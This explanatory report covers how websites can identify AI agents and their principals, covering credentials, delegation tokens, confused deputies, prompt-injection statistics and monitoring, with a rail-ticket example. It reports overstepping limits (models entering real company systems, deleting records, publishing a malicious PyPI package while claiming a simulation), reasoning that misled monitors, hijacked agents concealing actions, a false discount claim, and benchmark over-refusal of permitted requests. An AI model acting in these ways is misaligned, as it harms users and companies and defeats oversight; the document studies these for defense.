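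## Who vouches for an agent and for the person behind it?

A website can check which key made a signature, but someone still has to connect that key to a person or company that can answer for the agent. Operators already do this for their own products, but few websites can make a similar check on the person instructing the agent. Several proposals would fill this gap, but an impostor could exploit all of them, and the ones that make people easiest to hold responsible also make them easiest to track.

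### IDs that lead back to the operator

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The operator issues the ID and attaches information to it, such as the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

Ana's agent and the thief's would therefore have different IDs, even though they are the same product. The rail company could not tell from the IDs which agent was the thief's, because the operator would give his agent a genuine ID too. But once Ana reported the fraud, the company could send the operator the ID that the thief's agent had used. If the operator had recorded which customer had each ID, it could find the thief's account and close it.

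IDs also help when an agent causes trouble on many sites at once. A forum can block an agent that spams it, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If every forum reports the same ID, the operator can shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues also consider a scammer whose agent creates other agents, possibly through several operators, to make phone calls. If the phone company had recorded their IDs, investigators could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The researchers expect the IDs mainly to save time, since investigators could also try to trace the calls through internet providers.

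The scheme relies heavily on the operator. The thief can get a new ID by starting a new chat, so blocking one ID achieves little unless the operator also acts against his account. Someone who runs an agent on his own computer has no operator to issue an ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. They describe how existing cryptography could prevent people from altering or forging IDs, but do not address whether a site should trust the issuer.

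*AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI systems that write scientific papers, links each system to a named person by requiring whoever registers it to log in with an ORCID, an identifier for researchers. If a paper turns out to contain fabricated data, the ORCID shows who is responsible. This suits science, where authors usually want credit, but few people would want their name publicly attached to every errand an agent runs for them.

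### Cards that operators write themselves

Web Bot Auth lets a site find an agent's public key but gives it little information about who runs the agent. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose an agent card to supply this information. The card is a short file in which the operator can give its name, a contact address, the agent's purpose, how many requests to expect, and whether users or an automatic crawler trigger them.

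The operator writes all of this itself. The draft makes it hard to use someone else's web address, because a site fetches the card from the address that identifies the agent, and the card must repeat that address exactly. But an impostor could use his own address, such as rail-helper.example, and publish a card there that describes an honest shopping assistant.

A registry is a list of such cards. Anyone can publish a registry, even as a file on GitHub, and a site can add agents to its own list by hand. If an agent misbehaves, the registry's owner can remove it and notify subscribed sites. The owner also decides what to check before adding an agent and what counts as misbehavior, so a site has to judge how careful each owner is.

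### Know your agent

Banks must check their customers' identities under rules known as "know your customer". Companies that sell identity checks now promote a similar check for AI agents, called "know your agent". One of them, Persona (2026), argues that every action an agent takes should be traceable to the verified person or organization that authorized it. Otherwise, a log records what the agent did but not who is accountable.

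Another company, Vouched, wrote KYA-OS, a standard for agent identity and delegation, and donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Vouched's *Agentic Identity Series* (2026), a set of online seminars, covers signed credentials that contain an agent's spending limits. Vouched also advertised a live demonstration in which a person withdraws an agent's authority and the next payment fails in under a second. That speed would let Ana cancel her errand on Wednesday, at least at shops that check the same system. But a demonstration by the standard's developer is weak evidence of how the standard would work across thousands of shops.

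An impostor would probably attack the identity check. Persona expects attackers to use convincing deepfakes, so a thief with Ana's documents might enroll as Ana by imitating her face on video. A thief who enrolls under his own name is less dangerous, because the rail company can compare his name with the one on the account.

Vouched's seminars also cover decentralized identifiers (DIDs). A DID is a text string that leads to a file containing its holder's public keys. The holder creates it without asking a central authority and, with some types, can replace the keys while keeping the same identifier. The rail company could use a DID to confirm that today's agent is the one Ana linked to her account last month. But a stranger's DID is no evidence of who he is, because nobody checked his identity when he created it. The company would also need a credential about him from an issuer it trusts.

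### One credential for each person

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without showing which person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) bases the idea on AI systems' inability to pass as a person offline or break the best modern cryptography. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The check usually depends on an earlier offline event, such as a visit to collect a passport. The person can then prove to any site that she holds a valid credential.

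A credential holder could also use the credential to vouch for an agent. An online marketplace would then know that a real person was behind each shopping assistant. It could also notice that five assistants making low offers for the same bicycle all belonged to one buyer, who was trying to convince the seller that the bicycle was worth less. If an agent broke the rules, the marketplace could suspend its owner's credential and stop the owner from returning with a new account.

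Proof of personhood alone would not help Ana, because the thief is a real person too. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a site sometimes needs to verify a particular principal. Their credentials also give each person a lasting pseudonym on each site. If Ana had linked hers to her rail account when she opened it, the thief's agent could not show it, so the company could refuse the purchase.

### What a new identity costs

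In a Sybil attack, one party obtains many identities and uses them as if they belonged to different people. Adler and colleagues give an example from 2017, when bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission after it asked for the public's views on net neutrality.

A thief can also use identities one after another. Suppose he makes €90 from each stolen ticket and the rail company bans an identity after three frauds. Each identity is then worth €270 to him. If a new one costs €10, the bans barely affect him, but if it costs €300, he loses money. The company can also detect fraud sooner, and banning each identity after one stolen ticket would reduce its value to €90.

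The proposals differ in what a new identity requires and in who can act after misconduct.

| Proposal | What a new identity requires | After misconduct | How an impostor could enroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's ID | An account and a new chat | The operator can close the account | Open another account |
| Agent card | A web address | Registries can remove the agent | Register another address |
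| DID alone | Often just a new key pair | Each site can block it | Create another DID |
| Know-your-agent credential | An identity check | The issuer or principal can withdraw it | Use stolen documents and a deepfake |
| Personhood credential | A check for an existing credential | Each site can suspend it | Borrow or rent someone else's |

Adler and colleagues argue that phone numbers and email addresses are poor barriers because attackers can easily get several. A limit of one credential per person from each issuer is much stricter. With five issuers, an attacker could get at most five credentials in his own name. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power over its users.

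The limit doesn't stop a thief from paying other people for their credentials. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA, and Adler and colleagues expect similar businesses to develop if one credential can verify any number of accounts. Suspension should raise the price, because the lender could lose her own access to the site. But someone who never travels by train would lose little by lending her credential to a thief who wants tickets.

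Someone without a valid ID may not even need to borrow one, because a person who has one can buy the goods and pass them on. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor.

Attackers can also target the issuers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that agent IDs may depend on certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites' keys, and would then share those authorities' security weaknesses. A dishonest issuer of personhood credentials could create extra ones for its own use, and Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits to detect this.

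### The dispute over gatekeepers

Many sites will rely on a list of vetted agents, such as Cloudflare's. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that developers have to apply to Cloudflare, comply with its policy and reach a minimum amount of traffic. Cloudflare also removes agents whose traffic stops, and lists them again when it resumes. A small developer could therefore be stuck, because its agent needs traffic to be listed, but sites may block it until it is.

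Cloudflare also sells the filtering service that uses the list. Agent Community says this arrangement protects Cloudflare's business from competitors, and it argues for a directory that doesn't depend on any one company.

Under its *DRAFT Charter*, the IETF's Web Bot Auth group should similarly avoid creating new "choke points" around the identity of automated visitors, and should pay attention to barriers for new bots and sites. The charter also excludes sharing information about bots' reputations from the group's work, which keeps the group from creating an official blacklist but leaves reputation to companies such as Cloudflare.

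There is a good case for vetting. Agent Community accepts part of it, that manual checks and traffic minimums keep the label trustworthy. If Cloudflare listed every agent with a valid signature, it would also list rail-helper.example, and sites would soon stop trusting the list. A traffic minimum also makes Sybil attacks harder, because an impostor has to build up traffic under each new name.

In Cloudflare's defense, the protocol also doesn't require anyone to use the company's list. A site can check a signature itself, and the proposal by Guerreiro and colleagues, two of whom work at Cloudflare, would let anyone run a competing registry.

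That choice will matter only if sites use it. Small shops are likely to keep their filtering company's default settings, so an agent that a large network refuses could lose access to many of them at once. The critics' concern is therefore more convincing about default lists than about the protocol. A neutral directory would reduce one company's power, but someone would still have to pay for the vetting and decide which agents to refuse.

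A refusal matters more with personhood credentials, because it excludes a person rather than a product. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could keep credentials from dissidents. They also cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on such documents would leave them out at first.

### How identifiers let sites link a person's errands

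Identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, according to Flanagan. It came up in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. She thinks the best reason to identify an agent may be to settle who is liable when something goes wrong, but she worries about what identifying agents could reveal about their users.

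An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. In Flanagan's example, visits to airline websites show only that someone is thinking of flying, but her instructions to an agent might reveal a medical condition, her budget, and a job interview she wants to hide from her employer.

If Ana's agent showed the same ID everywhere, the rail company, a clinic and a job site could compare their records and discover they shared a customer, even without knowing her name. Chan and colleagues liken this to tracking with cookies. An ID that lasts for one chat session reveals less, but an agent that runs for months would build up a long history under one ID. If the operator keeps a list of which customer had which ID, a hacker could steal it or a government could demand it.

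Unlinkable credentials go further than selective disclosure, because they give sites no shared identifier or signature to compare. Adler and colleagues require that sites be unable to link a person's visits through her credential, even if they cooperate with the issuer. One way to achieve this starts with a secret number, s, which Ana's wallet chooses and the issuer signs without seeing. For each site, the wallet uses a hash function to calculate

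pseudonym = H(s, name of the site)

It sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that shows the site that the issuer signed the number behind the pseudonym, without revealing the number or the signature. The rail company sees the same pseudonym each time Ana returns, so it can recognize or suspend her. The clinic sees a different one, and the issuer can't connect the two because it doesn't know s.

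Unlinkable credentials protect Ana's privacy only partly, because sites can link her visits by other means, such as her browser fingerprint or email address. The rail company may also need her name for the ticket anyway. The credentials would help her more when her agent compares prices or posts in a forum.

Pseudonyms make it harder to hold people responsible for what their agents do. A site can suspend a pseudonym, but someone who loses money because of an agent can't sue one. Adler and colleagues note that legal proposals to make people liable for their agents depend on being able to identify them, which a personhood credential alone does not allow.

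Lost phones cause another problem in the design above. If Ana lost the phone holding her secret number, the issuer would have to sign a new number, and all her pseudonyms would change. A thief who had been suspended could pretend to have lost his phone and return under a new pseudonym. The issuer could limit replacements, but it would then have to keep more information about its users.

Persona's demand that every action be traceable to a verified person therefore conflicts with unlinkability. As a compromise, Chan and colleagues suggest including the user's identity in an ID only when the stakes are high, and perhaps letting only government authorities see it. For Ana's ticket, the rail company could receive a pseudonym while her operator kept her name in case of a legal dispute. This would protect her from tracking by shops but not from a careless operator or an intrusive government.

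### Government work in late 2026

In the United States, much of the official work is happening at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. They asked the public how an agent could prove its authority and how to tie its identity to a human's. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

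The project will start with agents that businesses use internally, where a company has more control over both the agents and the systems they visit. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so the initial project does not cover the rail company's problem.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* advised giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to whoever operates them, instead of letting them use people's passwords. NIST acknowledges that this is harder with consumer agents, because a company has little or no control over them. The FIDO Alliance is working on ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes this as an early effort. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is just as easy.

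The project has moved slowly. NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines for protecting access tokens in September, and in October it published a second post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But in November, NCCoE was still asking for comments on the project's official page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which had no project description. "SI" stands for superintelligence. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term instead of AI.

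NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to produce voluntary guidelines and support standards that industry develops, so it will not force companies to identify their agents.

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act sets a legal duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Chan and colleagues point out that people who are told this may still not know which system it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that identifiers could become part of such duties. The EU is also developing digital identity wallets, which Adler and colleagues list among efforts to let people prove facts about themselves while revealing as little as possible. These wallets are for people, but one could in principle sign a delegation to an agent, as a wallet can under AP2.

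Other governments' identity systems vary widely in how much privacy they offer. Adler and colleagues described several as they stood in 2024. British Columbia had a credential similar to the one they proposed. Estonia's identity card let citizens sign contracts online but did not hide who had signed. In India, private companies needed government approval to identify people by their national Aadhaar number. Privacy advocates had criticized a proposal by Chinese authorities for a national system that would link people's online activity to their legal identities.

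## What if the credential is genuine but the agent misbehaves?

A website can check every signature correctly and still sell a ticket that Ana did not want. A thief may have her agent's key, the agent may be signing for another program, text on a web page may have redirected the agent, or it may have gone too far in trying to finish the errand. The limits in her delegation token still apply in each case, but they stop only the actions she thought to rule out. To catch the rest, someone has to watch what the agent does. That is probably easier with a known agent than with an unfamiliar one, but an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

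### Four ways to a wrong purchase

Suppose Ana's agent holds the token from the earlier example. The token lets it buy one ticket from the rail company, for at most €150, by Friday, and works only with the agent's private key.

| What happens | Which check no longer helps | What still protects Ana |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the token and the private key | Proof of the key, because he can now sign | The limits on price, number and date; Ana can revoke the token |
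| The agent signs requests for another program | Proof of the key, because the right agent did sign | The same limits |
| Hidden text makes the agent buy a ticket for a stranger | All the identity checks, because the agent, key and token are genuine | The same limits, and the passenger's name if the token includes it |
| The agent claims a student discount for Ana, who is not a student | The price limit, because the false claim brings the fare under €150 | The other limits, and any check the rail company makes on students |

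Lending is harder to prevent than theft. A secure chip can stop anyone from copying the agent's key, but the agent can still use the key to sign whatever a fare-comparison program asks it to. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) explains that proof of possession restricts who can use a token but doesn't require that the use follow from the original request. If Ana's agent obtained a separate, narrower token for the fare-comparison program, the rail company would at least know that a second program was involved.

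In the student fare example, the agent exceeds its permission while pursuing its task. Ana's token limits what the agent may spend, but not what it may tell the rail company on her behalf.

### Stolen tokens and stolen sessions

Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from at least August 8 to August 18, 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from these accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, according to CyberScoop. Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, revoked the tokens on August 20.

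The tokens were genuine, so the attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. But the tokens' limits reduced the damage. The tokens for Drift's email feature gave the attacker access to the Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift, but not to other accounts at the same companies. Likewise, a thief with Ana's token and key could buy one ticket but could not change her password.

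A thief can also steal access to the agent product itself. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords and session cookies from infected computers. Okta, which sells login security, examined data from 5,871 infected machines after a Telegram channel released the data for free on August 2, 2026. It found 561 different login tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of which had not expired. Okta did not report trying the tokens, and the provider may already have cancelled some.

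That month, Anthropic told some users that malware had probably infected their computers (Paganini, 2026, *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*). It signed out the affected accounts, revoked the stolen tokens and refunded unauthorized charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*. The thieves had mainly used up people's paid subscriptions. But a thief inside Ana's session could also give orders to her agent, which would sign them with its own key. The rail company would see no unfamiliar key or customer ID.

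Device-Bound Session Credentials address this by tying a session to one device, so a copied cookie doesn't work on another. Chrome for Windows has supported them since March 2026, but each website must also add support, and Okta says adoption is still at an early stage. They don't help if the thief can control Ana's computer while she is signed in.

### The confused deputy

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its real authority on their behalf. *Proof-of-Continuity* retells the classic example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to save debugging output under the name of a billing file in that folder. The compiler overwrote the billing file, which the user had no permission to change.

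The paper defines the problem by four conditions, and a hidden instruction in a timetable meets all of them:

1. The requester lacks a permission. The timetable's author may not charge Ana's card.
2. The deputy has it. Ana's agent may charge the card.
3. The requester sends the deputy a request. The author hides one in the timetable.
4. The deputy uses the permission as a result. The agent buys the stranger's ticket.

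The timetable's author never contacts the rail company's checkout, so the company has no impostor to detect there.

AI agents make the problem harder because they read instructions and information in the same stream of text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this can lead to an unauthorized payment when several agents work together. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it only had permission to read. The finance agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can authenticate the finance agent but cannot detect that the request came from an email.

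Software can also lose a restriction without any attacker. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service then checks the credential correctly and delivers the summary to Bob. If Ana's operator turned "one ticket for Ana" into "may buy tickets", the rail company would have the same problem.

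### Can models tell whose request to follow?

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make these decisions themselves. It contains 135 pairs of office tasks in which the request stays the same but the authority behind it changes. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone, and a label above the memo names its author as either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. The agent should send the list if the colleague wrote the memo and refuse if the outsider did. It passes only if it gets both right, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

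The researchers ran ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in April and May 2026.

| What the system provides | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests completed | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Author labels and a list of permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus an ideal check that blocks every forbidden action | 100% | 63% | 63% |

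Without information about authority, the two halves of a pair look identical to the model, so the 5.8% reflects random variation. This condition is realistic, since none of the four related open-source agent systems the researchers examined gave the model a list of what its user was allowed to do.

The ideal check didn't raise the score further because it can block an action but can't make a model take one. In 22% of the failures the researchers examined on permitted requests, the model refused because the information seemed sensitive and cited no missing permission. These failures also matter for security, because a person whose agent refuses too often may give it broader access or switch to a less cautious one.

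Some checks are much easier than others to build outside the model. Ordinary software can look up whether a user may open a file, just as the rail company can compare a fare with €150. To stop an agent from acting on a request hidden in a document, the software must know which text caused the action. The rail company sees that text only if it appeared on the company's own pages, and even then the company doesn't know whether the agent followed it.

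### How often does prompt injection work?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and didn't mention it in its final answer to the user.

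The attackers knew more than real attackers usually would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Even a low success rate per attempt can put many users at risk, because an attacker can discard hundreds of failed texts and post a successful one on a page that many agents read.

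Newer models resist attacks better. Claude Opus 5's browser agent resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on its system card from July 2026. In a broader test, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Repeated attempts can greatly increase the success rate. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 57.1% even with safeguards.

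The result for Opus 5 is a real improvement, but it covers one company's agent and a fixed set of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues showed that defenses which had stopped nearly all known attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them. The rail company also has to serve customers whose agents run on weaker models.

### Known models that went too far

An agent can exceed its permission even when nobody has hijacked it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a secret. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

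Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems. It almost never questioned this assumption, and went on to download user data and delete records. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

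Claude Mythos 5's behavior was more worrying. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Its behavior did not meaningfully change when Anthropic made the evidence clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped by itself once it realized its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

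Anthropic knew exactly which models were running and who had started them, so better identification would not have prevented the incidents.

These tests were very different from buying a train ticket, because Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks and given the models offensive tasks. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and the models did not try to hide what they had done. Still, Ana's agent might make a mistake like Opus 4.7's if it found her sister's card saved in the rail account and assumed it could use the card because the checkout page offered it.

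In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

### Checking authority again at payment

One remedy is to treat permission to browse and permission to pay separately. In the Authority Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues designed, an agent's session credential lets it gather information and propose a purchase, but payment systems must refuse to accept it as permission to pay. Ana's ticket would go through these steps:

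1. The agent proposes a €90 ticket.
2. The system writes the payer, seller, amount, purpose and other details in a fixed format and calculates a hash of them.
3. It checks that Ana's permission is still valid and covers this purchase, and sets aside €90 of her budget.
4. It issues a credential for that hash, which works once and expires within minutes.
5. The payment system calculates the hash again from the payment it is about to make. If the hashes match and nobody has used the credential, it uses up the credential and pays.

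If Ana cancels the agent's permission on Wednesday, the check in step 3 can stop a purchase on Thursday. Riskier purchases need a check based on more recent information. For a small payment to a familiar seller, a saved record of valid permissions may be enough, but a large payment to a new seller requires a live check.

Someone who steals the session credential cannot pay with it. But if hidden text makes the agent propose a €90 ticket for a stranger, the proposal may pass every check, because the seller is familiar, the price is within the limit, and the final payment matches the proposal. To block the purchase, the system would also have to check the name on the ticket, since Ana allowed only tickets in her own name.

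Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot stop an attacker who controls a legitimate agent while the agent can still use its key, or help a person tricked into approving a payment. It is also unknown how often the checks would delay or block honest purchases.

The check also has to be repeated before the request goes out because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Shops can often recognize an accidental repeat by its ID, but if a request times out, the agent may choose a different train, which looks like a new purchase. The Authority Protocol therefore requires the payment system to find out what happened to the first payment before submitting another.

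### Keeping secrets away from the agent

Another remedy is to have separate software hold the passwords, tokens and keys. Zhou and Zhang describe two such systems. In MiniScope, an intermediary makes requests for the agent without showing it any reusable credentials. In SUDP, the user approves a description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation.

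Hiding credentials from the model protects better against theft than against misuse. If the intermediary accepts every request from the agent, it becomes a confused deputy itself. SUDP avoids this by requiring the user's approval to match the operation, but Ana then has to read the approval request carefully enough to notice a stranger's name.

The separate software is also an attractive target. An attacker who broke into a custodian serving many people might be able to use all their credentials, as the thief did with Drift's stored tokens.

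### What attestation can prove

Attestation is signed evidence of what software a machine is running. Typically, a secure chip records a hash of the software as it loads and signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The rail company, or a service it trusts, can compare this hash with the hash of the version the operator published.

This would expose an agent whose harness had been modified, for instance to remove its spending checks. It could also stop a thief who copied a token to his own machine, if the token worked only with a key that the chip released to the approved software. But the thief's copy of the genuine product would pass, and so would Ana's agent after a prompt injection, because the injection changes the text the agent reads but not its software. Blackburn and colleagues make the same distinction in their protocol, where registration and attestation establish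 what an agent is and a separate record establishes what it may do.

Customers who use language models through a provider's programming interface, or API, have a similar problem. They cannot see which model answers, and the provider could save money by running a smaller or compressed one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the published models. Eleven services gave a different distribution of answers. The test does not need the provider's cooperation, but it requires a trusted copy of the model.

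Such tests become less reliable when the provider tries to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests using only the text of the answers performed poorly when the changes to the model were subtle or when the provider swapped in a different model for only some requests. They suggest using secure hardware to prove which model is running. This proof, called attestation, could give a definite answer for each request, but only if the provider installs the hardware and the customer trusts its manufacturer.

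The rail company can use both methods to identify which product or model is visiting, but the genuine model can still wrongly claim a student discount for Ana.

### Is a known agent easier to monitor than a stranger?

Misbehavior should be easier to detect once the agent has been identified. With an unidentified visitor, a detector has to allow for every browser, product and person that might visit. Once a signature has identified the product, the detector can compare the visit with that product's usual behavior. If the agent also presents a delegation token, the site can check the visit against the authorized task. An agent with permission to buy one ticket has no obvious reason to open the page for changing Ana's password, however ordinary its clicks look.

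The Drift theft left this kind of trace. Larsen and colleagues listed unusual software names and connections through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and advised companies to look for strange activity by Drift's account. A company that knew how Drift normally connected could have noticed the difference. But the attacker kept exporting data for at least ten days, so such traces help only if someone is looking for them and can act quickly.

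Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts of the incidents, with mixed results. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Claude Fable 5's filters against cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the filters in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two. Because the tests used known cases, they don't show how often the monitors would interrupt legitimate work.

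Another set of monitors reviewed the models' written reasoning afterward. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the four, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Access to an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching misbehavior if the monitor accepts the agent's explanation. Final answers can also hide problems. Dziemian and colleagues found thousands of successful attacks that left the user with no sign that anything had gone wrong. A monitor needs to compare what an agent writes with what it does.

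Finding rare misconduct also takes a lot of work, even with complete records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because it left out the relevant transcripts. A later search covered 481 million. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A rail company would have far fewer visits to check, but much less information about each one.

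None of these tests compares the two problems on the same visits, so they don't show how much easier it is to monitor a known agent. They do support the claim that it is easier when the agent does something unrelated to its task, such as exporting a whole database. The evidence is much weaker when the wrong action looks like part of the task. If Ana's agent buys a €90 ticket for a stranger, the rail company can see nothing unusual except the passenger's name, and people often buy tickets for others.

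Ana's operator is better placed to catch this. CaMeL, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks the source of each piece of information and checks that source before the agent acts. An operator using such a system could notice that the passenger's name came from a timetable, not from Ana, and block the purchase before the request reached the rail company.

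## What should a site do with an agent that shows no credential?

A site should usually let an unidentified agent read its pages, but check with the account holder before the agent makes a risky purchase. Signing is voluntary and many honest agents don't do it, so a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. If impostors are rare, most of the agents flagged by even a good detector will be honest. Whether a site should block a flagged agent depends on how much harm would come from blocking an honest agent or admitting an impostor. The site can reduce the harm from either mistake by limiting what any visitor can do.

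### How a detection product treats unsigned agents

Fingerprint, a company that sells visitor identification to websites, reports an AI agent's identity as "signed" if its requests carry a valid signature, or as "verified" if the signature is valid and only the provider itself operates the agent. Some agents, including Grok Bot and Meta's Muse, leave most or all of their traffic unsigned. Fingerprint recognizes them from browser signals, but reports their identity as unknown and gives them the verdict "bad" because they have not proved who they are. The company adds that this "doesn't mean they're malicious."

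Fingerprint's verdict can only be good, bad or not detected, so a site that blocks every "bad" visitor turns away Muse's users along with password-guessing programs. Fingerprint also reports the name, provider and category of each agent it recognizes, so a site can write a separate rule for Muse. But for some generic automation it gives only the verdict, and that group could easily include a legitimate agent from a small developer.

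Fingerprint says its product distinguishes "authorized AI agents" from malicious bots. A signature can't show that the customer behind an agent had permission, so "authorized" can only describe the agent product. If the thief uses ChatGPT's cloud browser and Ana uses Muse, Fingerprint labels the thief's agent "signed" and Ana's "bad".

A missing signature is weak evidence that an agent is an impostor. Suppose a site receives a million agent sessions, 1,000 of them from impostors, and that half of the honest agents sign but no impostors do. The unsigned sessions then include all 1,000 impostors and 499,500 honest agents, so about 0.2% of unsigned sessions are from impostors, compared with 0.1% of all sessions. The evidence is even weaker if some impostors use a product that signs.

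### How often is an alarm right?

Now suppose the site runs a behavioral detector on the same million sessions, and the detector catches 95% of impostors and wrongly flags 1% of honest agents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest agents | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All agents | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (8.7%) are correct because of the base-rate problem. There are 999 honest agents for every impostor, so the 1% of honest agents flagged by mistake outnumber the 95% of impostors caught by more than ten to one.

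Catching the last 50 impostors would hardly help. If a detector caught all 1,000 but still flagged 1% of honest agents, only 9.1% of the agents it flagged would be impostors. If it still missed those 50 but flagged only 0.1% of honest agents, that share would be 49%.

A site also could not expect a detector as good as the one in this example against a thief who uses the same product as his victim, since their agents may behave alike. In the earlier example, 12% of thieves' agents and 2% of delegates' agents entered a new email address. A rule that flagged every new address would catch 120 of the 1,000 impostors here but also flag 19,980 honest agents, so only 0.6% of its flags would be right.

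Flags are right more often where impostors are more common, such as on a login page during a password-guessing attack. A site should therefore estimate the share of impostors separately for logging in, paying and reading, and update those estimates during an attack.

### When is blocking worth the cost?

Let p be the chance that a particular visitor is an impostor. Wrongly blocking an honest agent costs B, which includes the lost sale and the customer's annoyance. Wrongly allowing an impostor costs L. On average, blocking the visitor costs (1 − p)B and allowing it costs pL, so blocking is cheaper when

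p > B / (B + L)

The costs differ greatly between buying something and reading a page. The table gives two illustrative cases.

| Request | B | L | Block if p is above | Is a flag with p = 8.7% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy something | $5 | $200 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Read a page | $0.05 | $0.01 | 83% | No |

An agent that reads a page may bring a customer, and serving one more page costs the site almost nothing, so the site should let flagged agents read. A publisher whose articles are its product would set L much higher and might decide not to let them.

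For purchases, the formula favors blocking even though more than nine flags in ten are wrong. But it compares only two options, and a shop can also ask the account holder to confirm. Suppose each such check costs the shop 50 cents, counting the customers who give up, and stops 90% of impostors. If all million sessions are attempts to buy something, the shop's choices look like this:

| Policy | Cost of blocking honest agents or running checks | Loss to impostors | Total |
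|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everyone | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Block flagged agents | $49,950 | $10,000 | $59,950 |
| Check flagged agents | $5,470 | $29,000 | $34,470 |
| Check everyone | $500,000 | $20,000 | $520,000 |

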